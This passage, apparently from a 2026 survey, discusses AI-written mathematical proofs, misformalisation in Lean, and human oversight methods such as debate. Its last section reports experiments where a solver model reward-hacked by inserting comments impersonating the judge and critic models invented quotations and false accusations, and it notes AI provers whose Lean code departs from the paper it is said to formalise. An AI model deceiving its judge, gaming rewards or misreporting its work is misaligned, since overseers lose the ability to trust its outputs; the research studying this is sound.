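Differences in definitions can be harmless if the author explains them. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) has a table that matches the paper's theorems with their Lean versions and notes where the form differs. One formal definition requires every point in a graph to have at least 7 neighbours, while the paper's definition requires only 5. The difference does not matter because every point in the graphs the paper uses has more than 7 neighbours.

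The remaining gap is between the formal proof and the accompanying paper. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof wrongly factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², since at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted the result. The formal proof is correct, but it does not translate the argument ChatGPT received or make that argument valid.

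### The argument over forced Navier–Stokes

In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with about 230,000 lines of Lean. If u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f and ∇ · u = 0.

OpenAI proved that for every viscosity ν > 0 there is a smooth force f that makes the speed of a fluid initially at rest grow without limit as time t approaches 1, while the fluid's total energy stays bounded.

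Critics questioned whether OpenAI's result solves the famous problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official description, by Charles Fefferman, offers four alternatives, A to D, and a proof of any one counts as a solution. A and B say that smooth solutions always exist when there is no outside force. C and D allow a force and say that smooth solutions can break down. OpenAI's result establishes C and D. Liu objects that this is not the unforced problem, which experts expect to be much harder and find more interesting. The force matters a great deal here, because a fluid at rest stays at rest without one.

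OpenAI said it had resolved the Millennium Prize problem but did not intend to claim the prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treats that decision as a sign of how OpenAI rates its own claim. Fefferman, however, told Quanta Magazine that he "was thrilled that the problem was solved".

According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI used the formal statement already in the public repository and changed only technical details such as notation, rather than choosing a convenient statement. The dispute is therefore about whether C and D express the question mathematicians cared about, which no proof assistant can decide. The dispute became less important in November, when Buckmaster and Alpöge released their proof that solutions can break down without any force.

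Liu also writes that people disputed whether the formal statement captures the informal one, and cites Bastounis and colleagues. But Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean has established the theorem. They object that Lean did not check the argument in OpenAI's paper, although OpenAI describes the code as a formalisation of the paper's results.

One of their two examples concerns a function F on a torus, which we can write as a sum of waves with frequencies k = (k₁, k₂). The proof has to solve an equation that divides the size of each wave by a number that may be small. This costs at most one factor of 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives of the solution costs another m. In the paper, OpenAI assumes bounds on m + 4 derivatives of F, which make the waves shrink like (1 + |k|)^−(m+4). What remains is

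(1 + |k|)^(−(m+4) + 1 + m) = (1 + |k|)⁻³.

The sum of these terms over all k converges, because in two dimensions any power below −2 is enough. The Lean version assumes bounds on m + 5 derivatives, which leaves a power of −4, so it proves a weaker estimate than the one in the paper. The final theorem is unaffected because F has infinitely many derivatives, but a mathematician who wants to use the stronger estimate elsewhere cannot rely on the Lean proof for it.

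Their other example is a bound on the effect of pressure. The bound in the paper depends on one measure of the velocity, while the Lean version also depends on the velocity's gradient and has a substantially different proof. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for mismatches in both places, then worked through the differences themselves. Each search took about three minutes.

They do not claim that either of OpenAI's written estimates is false. They also did not sample proofs, so their study does not estimate how often mismatches occur. They think OpenAI's companion paper on the Euler equations very likely has similar mismatches, but they have not examined it carefully.

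Such mismatches are unsurprising, because an AI system typically revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it. If a written step is wrong or awkward to formalise, the system can replace it with a different step in the code. That is fine for readers who only want to know whether the theorem is true, but a referee still needs to read the paper for anyone who wants to learn the method from it.

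### The objection to the Connes result

Another dispute began with a result OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026. Every group G has an associated von Neumann algebra, L(G). Alain Connes conjectured in the early 1980s that L(G) determines G if G meets two conditions. One is a strong rigidity condition called property (T). The other, ICC, means that G is infinite and that every conjugacy class except that of the identity is infinite (MathWorld, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*). To disprove the conjecture, OpenAI had to find different groups that meet both conditions and have the same algebra.

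OpenAI built its groups by combining one group H with different commutative groups D. Two choices of D can have the same size but different addition. For example, pairs of bits and the numbers modulo 4 both have four elements, but addition carries from one binary digit to the next only in the numbers modulo 4. As a result, 1 has order four modulo 4, while no pair of bits has order above two. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, explains that the algebra can lose this difference. The combined groups still differ, because H has no elements of finite order except the identity, so elements of order four can only come from D.

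J. L. Nielsen objected that OpenAI's groups do not meet the conjecture's conditions. OpenAI released Lean code for the result, so an error within the proof is unlikely to explain any such mismatch. If Nielsen were right, the formal statement would probably omit one of the conditions or define it incorrectly.

Experts do not appear to have accepted the objection. Zhou describes OpenAI's groups as an infinite family that meets both conditions, and MathWorld and Liu also list the conjecture as disproved. Liu mentions a separate complaint that key ideas may have come from other researchers' unpublished work.

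The conjecture would be false even if Nielsen were right about OpenAI's groups. Zhou independently found another counterexample with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and had a draft proof by 27 July. Zhou keeps H and D fixed and changes how H acts on D. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, a paper on Anthropic's website, uses yet another pair of groups.

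Zhou checked only selected parts of the argument in Lean. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formalised mathematics, lists a formalisation of Zhou's counterexample as conditional, meaning that it assumes some of what it needs. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the file could easily miss these assumptions.

### How often formal statements are wrong

Browning and colleagues wrote Lean statements by hand for the main results of 50 papers in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. They reviewed each statement in depth, then had AI models look for errors. For *Paper2Lean* (2026), four optimisation experts compared an AI system's Lean statements with the 20 papers they came from. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five problem sets that developers use to test AI provers, including several versions of some.

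| Study | Formal statements | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Browning and colleagues | 50, by people | 11 with mistakes in the Lean version, 7 with assumptions missing from the paper |
| *Paper2Lean* | 494, by AI | 21 that do not match the paper |
| Ammanamanchi and colleagues | About 10,000, from several sources | 4,833 warnings, 398 of them confirmed mechanically |

The rates are 22% for mistakes in the *Annals* statements and about 4% for unfaithful statements in *Paper2Lean*. These rates don't show that AI systems translate more accurately than people, because the *Annals* statements are the main theorems of difficult papers, while *Paper2Lean* counts many individual items in each paper. In *Paper2Lean*, 7 of the 20 papers had at least one unfaithful statement, which matters to a reader who needs the whole paper to be right. Lean had accepted all of those developments, and none contained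 an unfinished proof.

The *Annals* figure may understate the problem for research mathematics. Browning and colleagues started with the papers whose statements were easiest to formalise, and 47 of the 50 were in the two easiest of their five categories. They corrected all the mistakes before releasing the collection, and nobody had found another by early October.

The 4,833 warnings do not give an error rate, because the same problem can appear in several versions and many warnings are about harmless steps. For example, the program warns about a division if it cannot prove that the divisor is nonzero, even if a person can see that it is. The 398 confirmed cases are more serious and include false statements and hypotheses that nothing satisfies.

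*Formal Conjectures* reports 291 corrected misformalisations among its 7,559 statements. In 48% of these misformalisations, the Lean code misrepresented the problem, and another 35% were semantic errors. Browning and colleagues later reported 511 corrections, but they count the repository's statements differently. Neither number includes unnoticed errors.

Many statements in the repository come from Erdős's problems, where a gap in the wording can let a solver avoid the hard part. For example, most of the technically correct answers in Google DeepMind's Erdős study solved a problem Erdős did not intend. Problem 978 had a similar loophole. The question is whether a polynomial f of degree k has infinitely many values that are not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. The answer is trivially no if some such power divides every value of f. Attempts to formalise the problem showed that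 it lacked a condition to rule out this case, as well as other conditions, and the published wording now includes them.

An error in the statement does not always spoil the result. Boris Alexeev obtained a proof of the repository's version of problem 124 from an AI system called Aristotle. That version contained an unintended extra hypothesis, which could have made the problem easier. Aristotle's proof did not use the hypothesis, so the result held without it.

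The risk of misformalisation also depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests AI systems on conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. These conjectures have a relatively low risk because most need only integers and elementary operations. A statement in modern geometry may depend on a long chain of definitions, and an error in any of them can change the statement's meaning.

### What the remedies miss

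One remedy is to publish the formal statement before anyone tries to prove it, so that a prover cannot adjust it to fit the proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open problems, publishes a Lean statement for each conjecture and counts a problem as solved only if comparator accepts the submission. Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and the proof about the six-dimensional sphere also have formal versions that prove statements from *Formal Conjectures*. But the published statement may be wrong, as it was for problem 124. Comparator cannot detect this, because it takes the published statement as given.

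Authors can also test their definitions by proving short lemmas about simple cases, much as Padhi tested formulas against known answers. For example, they can rule out a vacuous theorem by proving that at least one object satisfies all its hypotheses. About 36% of the statements in *Formal Conjectures* are tests or basic facts of this kind. Such tests miss any difference from the intended meaning that appears only in cases nobody tried, and an author who has misunderstood a concept may write tests that fit the misunderstanding.

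Google DeepMind regularly runs its prover AlphaProof on the repository to try both to prove and to disprove the statements. When it succeeds, the cause is usually a misformalisation, so a quick proof of a famous conjecture is a good reason to reread the formal statement. This check works less well when the statement is only slightly weaker than intended, because it may still be too hard for the prover, and if it is proved, the proof may look like a real success.

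Translating the Lean statement back into prose lets mathematicians who do not know Lean read it, but somebody still has to confirm that the prose matches the code. A language model that recognises a famous theorem may write down the familiar version and leave out an unusual condition in the code. Bastounis and colleagues make a similar point about proofs, that translating one from Lean into English does not show that the original paper used the same argument.

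Other tools use a language model to compare the two statements directly. Venturim and colleagues tested one on 98 definitions and results from three projects, and it classified about 92% of them correctly with either of two models. But when Gemini 3.8 Flash classified an item as fully formalised, it was wrong 17.9% of the time. GPT-6 Sol made no such mistakes but identified only about half of the fully formalised items. These two rates are rough because only seven of the 98 items were fully formalised. Venturim and colleagues advise having a person confirm any positive verdict before relying on it.

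Meta's experience supports this advice. In spring 2026 the company announced that AI systems had translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checks for faithfulness. Jack McCarthy, one of the Lean users who examined the results, looked at a book for which Meta had reported that 56% of the target statements were formalised. He could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error.

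Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always decide whether a piece of mathematical prose has a faithful translation. Their proof uses definitions that make sense only if certain equations have no solutions, and no program can determine in general whether such equations have solutions. The result rules out a perfect translator, but it does not show how often a good one would fail on ordinary papers.

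People remain the main check because the intended meaning is usually not written in a form a program can use. A program can compare two formal statements, but a person has to decide whether one of them expresses what the mathematicians meant. When Browning and colleagues could not tell what a published theorem meant, they asked its authors.

Checking the formal statement requires much less reading than checking the proof. For OpenAI's theorem about the two-dimensional shape, the statement depends on 24 of the project's 4,550 declarations. Shen and colleagues found that half of the 201 OpenAI theorems they examined rely on 17 or fewer supporting declarations, though one relies on 1,041. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites a similar finding by Kallel and El Louadi for another release of AI-written results.

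People who read a formal statement carefully can still miss mistakes. Mathematicians who knew Lean well reviewed the *Annals* statements and missed all 11 errors, which AI models found afterwards. The mathematicians then examined each reported problem by hand, since the fault could be in their own Lean statement or in the published theorem.

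## Proofs that are verified but not yet understood

When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, they could say that the hypothesis was true but not why. Even Levent Alpöge, who released the proof, had not yet mastered the mathematics around it. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical proof, which a mechanical procedure can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can grasp, explain and reuse. In the past a logical proof usually came with an intelligible one, because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas, but Alpöge released only a logical proof.

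Other AI-assisted proofs are easier to follow. On the day of the release, Tao (2026) ranked three new results by how "digested" they were in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and placed the Riemann proof last. The first, a proof that solutions of the Euler equations for fluid flow can break down, was written for human readers and also had a Lean version. The second was the Navier–Stokes proof by Buckmaster and Alpöge, in which a computer finds an approximate solution and the rest of the argument turns it into an exact one. That strategy is clear, but the proof still needed a proper write-up.

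### Attempts to read the Riemann hypothesis proof

Alpöge's four-page note contains a few clues. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, he set out to transfer a method from function fields, where mathematicians proved an analogue of the hypothesis long ago. The proof uses a long chain of theta lifts, which convert one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge credits Claude with choosing the chain's length. Nobody had yet explained why this works.

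Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, wrote the 112,827-line version that appeared on 25 November. About 76,000 of those lines are code. They also posted a longer edition, of about 300,000 lines, for people to read. They warned in the release, "No mathematician has read it through."

Rubinstein had already posted a 265-page guide, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini, for the case of the zeta function. It derives the hypothesis from an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes. The link between primes and zeros is much older than this proof. A zero with real part β makes such sums fluctuate by an amount that grows like x to the power β, where x is how far we sum. At x = 10¹², a zero with real part 0.6 would cause fluctuations on a scale about 16 times larger than a zero with real part 0.5. A strong enough upper bound therefore rules out zeros with real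 part greater than 1/2. The zeros covered by the hypothesis come in mirror-image pairs around 1/2, so none can have real part less than 1/2 either.

The guide reduces the upper bound, which is the hard part, to thirteen hypotheses in classical language. It proves none of them outright and lists what it takes from the Lean code. A reader can use the guide to follow the end of the argument but has to trust Lean for the rest.

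Other explanations followed within days. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists a 45-page outline of the shortened proof by Rubinstein and a 73-page account that Jimmie Adriazola directed and Claude drafted. The account includes a statement of which steps are taken on trust. Bartosz Naskręcki published a map of the proof linked to the Lean code, along with a reading of the compact edition by AI agents. No person had refereed that reading by 26 November. Anurag Sahay, Will Sawin and Lior Silberman proposed a large public collaboration whose goals include a proof that people can read. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

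AI-written explanations have to be checked too. If an explanation misdescribes a step, the theorem is still true, because the kernel checks only the Lean code. But a mathematician who tries to reuse that step will be misled, and no kernel can check whether the English matches the code.

A proof that an expert has read closely can be less reliable than one that nobody has read. In *Hurried Announcement* (2026), Ravi Vakil wrote that Brian Conrad had studied Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the same hypothesis for months and that it was "so far looking good". McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents then formalised the draft and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The whole argument was circular because it depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

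### The unit-distance paper

People checked the unit-distance disproof of May 2026 and explained it in the same paper. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs because some numbers are sums of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². A grid point far from the edge therefore has 16 others at distance √65, reached by steps such as (1, 8), (−8, 1) and (4, 7). If we shrink the grid so that √65 becomes 1, the n points form about 8n pairs one unit apart. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give more pairs.

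We can find these representations by factorising. If i is the square root of −1, then 65 = (2 + i)(2 − i)(3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying 2 + i by 3 + 2i gives 4 + 7i, and multiplying it by 3 − 2i gives 8 − i. These correspond to the two sums of squares, 4² + 7² and 8² + 1². Algebraic number theory studies factorisation in number systems like this one. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than a well-chosen grid, and OpenAI's model used algebraic number theory to show that some do.

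Because nine mathematicians had explained the argument, other geometers could learn the method as well as the answer.

Size probably explains much of the difference between the two cases. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that month that current models could write proofs of at most three or four pages, although unreleased ones could do better. Written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. But people were still explaining some important AI proofs in the autumn. In October, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reported that experts had worked out how a proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis worked.

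### What a proof is for

William Thurston, a geometer who won the Fields Medal, argued in 1994 that mathematicians mainly produce "human understanding" rather than theorems (quoted in Collas, 2026, *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*). He compared counting theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes. Someone with the printout has 10,000 correct facts but may have no idea why primes become rarer. On this view, an unexplained proof of the Riemann hypothesis would leave most of the work undone. Jeremy Avigad made a similar point to Castelvecchi in May, saying that people need to be in the loop because the goal of mathematics is to understand mathematical phenomena.

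Thurston's own career also shows the risk of understanding without proof. De Toffoli and Duede recall that Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn criticised him in 1993 for announcing one of his great theorems without complete proofs. Other mathematicians could neither rely on the result nor get much credit for filling in the details.

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that confidence in a theorem comes from a social process in which mathematicians read its proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein 2025) quotes their statement that almost no theorem had ever received a formal deduction or ever would. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture fits their description well. He posted it online in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted it to a journal, and mathematicians accepted it after several teams wrote long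 accounts filling in the details.

But this process can fail when everyone trusts the author. Vladimir Voevodsky, another Fields medallist, found years after publication that a key lemma in one of his important papers was wrong. He concluded that nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* argues that De Millo and his co-authors were right that accepting a proof is a social process but wrong about what people would do as part of it. For the Riemann hypothesis, dozens of people compiled code and compared statements instead of reading the argument.

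Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified but considers this an appeal to authority. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he writes that he does not know OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. He borrows the mathematician David Bessis's example that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. We see why this is true when we try to picture a line that meets the circle in three points and fail, an attempt that someone who only reads a certificate never makes.

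Relying on Lean differs from relying on an expert's opinion, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat Lean's check. But repeating the check only shows that the kernel accepts the proof, and most users have to trust the people who wrote the kernel. A harder problem for Friedman is that mathematicians constantly cite theorems they have not checked, so if knowledge requires studying every proof, they know much less than they think, even without AI.

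Hiroki Fukui's *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* divides a referee's work into five questions: whether the argument is correct, whether it proves what the paper claims, whether the result matters, whether others can understand it, and who deserves credit. A proof assistant answers the first and helps with the second. Fukui thinks human judgement moves to the work that remains, because people still have to choose the right statement beforehand and explain the proof afterwards. He calls the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and having an explanation an "understanding debt".

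This describes the Riemann hypothesis well, since experts had settled the formal statement years earlier and many people wanted an explanation. Fukui accepts that most mathematics is different, because authors usually choose the statement themselves and there may be nobody willing to write the explanation.

### More papers than readers

Mathematicians were producing papers faster than they could absorb them even before AI systems began to write proofs. Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, notes that many good papers have never been cited and that editors often struggle to find a single referee, even for great work. AI-written papers add to the load. Lauren Williams, one of First Proof's organisers, told Castelvecchi in May that AI models can produce convincing-looking work, and that checking it for mistakes takes a lot of time. Five months later OpenAI released its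 722 manuscripts all at once.

Many of those manuscripts are hard to read. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new and which are well known. She complains that OpenAI spread 372 results over 719 files without proper attribution. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, in *oai-math-revised* (2026), invited students, professors and enthusiasts to rewrite the papers. This may produce good explanations, but it moves the work of explaining from the company to volunteers.

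AI systems could do some of the explaining, but Terence Tao, quoted by McBurnett, calls their record "decidedly mixed" because they tend to dwell on trivialities and rush past the interesting parts. First Proof's referees had the same complaint. A better AI checker would leave experts with fewer wrong papers to read, but someone would still need to explain the correct ones.

The supply of expert readers could also shrink if mathematicians train fewer graduate students, who normally become the next referees. Weinreich reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, had stopped taking graduate students because he did not know how to guarantee them a research career. One mathematician's decision does not show a trend.

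### When a verdict is enough

Some uses of a theorem only require knowing that it is true. For decades, number theorists have published results of the form "if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". A reliable proof of Alpöge's version turns the results that rely on that version into theorems, even if nobody understands the proof.

Gary Miller's test for prime numbers is a practical example. If n is odd and not prime, a short calculation with some smaller number a will show this. Eric Bach showed that if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds, we never have to try values of a above 2(ln n)². For n near 10³⁰, this limit is about 9,500, so if no value up to the limit shows that n is composite, n is prime. A programmer who relies on this limit needs to know that the hypothesis is true and covers the right functions, whether its proof is one page or 17 million lines.

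Spotting a misleading definition requires understanding the statement but not its proof. An early version of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib did not exclude s = 1. The zeta function has no value there, but Lean has to assign one, and nobody had deliberately chosen it. If the value had been 0, s = 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed the problem, which they could do because they knew the zeta function well, without needing a proof of the hypothesis. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll later showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes s = 1 anyway.

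Extending a method usually requires the explanation. Take the line and the circle again. Where the line y = mx + c meets the circle x² + y² = 1, x satisfies

x² + (mx + c)² = 1.

A line meets a circle at most twice because substituting the line's equation into the circle's gives a quadratic equation, which has at most two solutions. (We solve for x, or for y if the line is vertical.) Somebody who knows this reason can replace the circle with a curve whose equation has degree 3 and conclude that a line meets it at most three times, unless the curve contains the whole line. Knowing only that the result about circles is true does not suggest this generalization.

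Fukui similarly argues that nobody can apply a method such as Alpöge's elsewhere until somebody understands it. But McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to a version of the hypothesis for whole families of number fields, assuming three published theorems. No complete account for human readers existed by then. AI systems may therefore be able to extend a method before people understand it, in which case people would also lack an explanation of the new theorem.

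An overseer who only has to decide whether to accept a theorem can therefore manage with a reliable verdict on its proof and a good understanding of the statement. That is not enough for someone who has to choose the next problem, teach the method or judge whether a weaker assumption would do.

### Whether people would still be able to check

Weinreich argues for rejecting AI in mathematics altogether, partly because mathematicians come to understand an argument by writing it themselves. He asks readers whether they better understand the papers they have refereed or the ones they have written. He also describes a chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The novice is guaranteed either a win and a loss or two draws, but learns nothing about chess. Diana Weinhold, the economist who carried messages between ChatGPT and Claude, was in a similar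 position, although she also contributed her own ideas.

Weinreich gives reasons to expect a loss of skill but does not measure one. The eye-tracking study by Inglis and Alcock is consistent with his view, since mathematicians looked for the unstated reasons between lines more than undergraduates did. But the mathematicians had read and written many more proofs than the students, so the study cannot separate the effect of reading proofs from the effect of writing them.

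If people stop proving things, the checks that depend most on human judgement may suffer first. Jaideep Sai Padhi, who had taken a single calculus course, caught errors by comparing results with known answers, and anyone can learn to run a kernel. Judging a statement takes more experience. Friedman describes explaining a problem to a famous mathematician, who quickly picked out hypotheses that Friedman and his adviser had needed months to find. Friedman attributes this to years of forming and testing mental pictures. The same ability would help a reader notice a missing condition in a formal statement, which the kernel cannot catch.

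Several mathematicians want to reward understanding directly. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving "motivated explanations" academic credit comparable to that for new proofs. Weinreich doubts that close reading can replace writing and suspects that companies will automate refereeing too. He suggests that anyone who can show that they understand a paper as well as an author would should be able to claim co-ownership of it, even after publication. Demonstrating this would take a lot of time, because explaining one paper in full to a sceptical audience can fill a graduate course.

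## Oversight methods tried on mathematical problems

People who cannot follow a proof can still run a proof checker on it or compare its results with known answers. Neither method helps much when the proof is written only in prose and nobody can test its conclusion. AI safety researchers have proposed other ways to judge such work. In some, a second AI system challenges the first one's answer. In others, researchers train a system to write answers that a weaker reader can check. Researchers often test these methods on school and competition mathematics.

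### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way to train AI systems, so users of the trained system can ask for an answer without running a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues leave it to experiments to settle whether this holds for each kind of question.

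One example is counting primes. Suppose Alice wrongly counts 91 as prime and says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Under the rules, she must split her total between the two halves of the range, so she claims 15 primes up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. Bob knows that the second half contains only 10 and challenges that claim. Alice splits that half again, and after six splits in all, only 91 is left. The judge, who has had to check only a few additions, finds that 91 is 7 × 13. For primes up to 10³⁰, about 100 splits would be enough.

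Irving and colleagues show how far this idea extends by replacing the human judge with a program H whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question q (for example, like its square). If Alice makes the even-numbered statements and Bob the odd-numbered ones, Alice can force a win when

there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

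On its own, H can answer the questions in the class P. If one system supplies a proof and H checks it, H can handle the class NP, which includes P. With H as the judge, perfect play and a polynomial number of statements, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. PSPACE includes NP, and most experts believe it is much larger. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that a judge can settle these problems without reading the whole debate, by looking up at most a constant times log n items in the transcript, where n is the length of the question.

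### Flaws that neither debater can find

This theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half contains the lie. A real debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that the number is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors. Alice splits the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of her ten claims is false, but Bob would have to factorise the number to find out which. If he guesses, he will probably challenge a true claim and lose.

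Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had come up in experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol in which Bob only estimates the probability that each of Alice's claims is true and does not have to find the mistake. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim, and the judge settles the last one. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she is right about the direction and loses if she is wrong.

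In the example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that all ten are equally suspect. Each claim then has a 90% chance of being true, although Bob rejects the argument as a whole. If Alice picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Alice can gain only by knowing more than Bob about where the flaw is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always choose probabilities that leave her almost no such advantage, and that doing so takes not much more computation than she uses. However, Alice must be limited to a few claims at a time, because their bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q claims, which is about a billion for ten claims.

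An honest Alice can win if she can answer every claim that her argument uses and the argument is stable. Stability means that if each claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fairly small number. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the conclusion that most studies support it is stable with ρ = 4. A proof with ten essential steps is less stable. If one step chosen at random is wrong, each step is wrong with probability 1/10, but the proof certainly fails, so ρ is 10.

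This makes the protocol inefficient for proofs. Training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to produce a useful signal, where d is the number of rounds. Splitting a 1,000-step proof into ten parts three times would take about 1,000 debates, so checking steps at random could work as well. The protocol is still safe in such cases, because a dishonest Alice cannot benefit from an unstable argument, but it may reject correct proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use the new protocol for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

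Their own work also shows how easily a proof can go wrong. An early version of their main theorem had an error in the definition of stability, which three of them found and corrected.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play this game on reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, not just to scale. But their largest model had only 8 billion parameters, its subclaims often had little to do with the original question, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. The experiment shows that the protocol is hard to train with small models, but it gives little evidence about whether stronger ones could learn it.

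### Training with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler form of debate on competition mathematics. One copy of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model solved a problem and another copy criticised the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

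Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a pattern known as reward hacking. It began to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak. This matters more in practice because someone without the correct answers would not know when to stop training.

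The main objection is that a critic can also learn to fool the judge. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but they acknowledge that a critic may need more space to explain a subtle error. They also mention a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues on easier problems, where the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections.

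The problem worsened when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. The critic then invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge, though the solver also used capital letters and accusations to persuade.

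These results mainly concern errors that change a final answer. The critic learned to point out steps the solver had actually skipped, which would be useful for finding unproved claims in research proofs. But a solution with faulty reasoning and a correct answer counted as a success, and a proof has no final answer to check against an answer key.

### When a critic helps

A critic can also help a judge without any special training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a model proposed a solution to a coding problem or logic puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. For three of five pairs of models, adding the critic cut the judge's false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed its false rejection rate. The critic could often give the judge something specific to check, such as an input that made the code fail.

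*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, adds three tests on competition mathematics, each with more than 700 problems. The tests use macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores badly.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Solution only | Solution and solver's defence | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
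|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count the first two pairs as successes because full debate beat consultancy, in which the solver defends its answer and nobody replies. But all three judges did worse after hearing that defence than after seeing the solution alone. Against that solution-only baseline, debate helped only the first pair. Much of debate's apparent benefit on mathematics therefore came from undoing the harm of one-sided advocacy.

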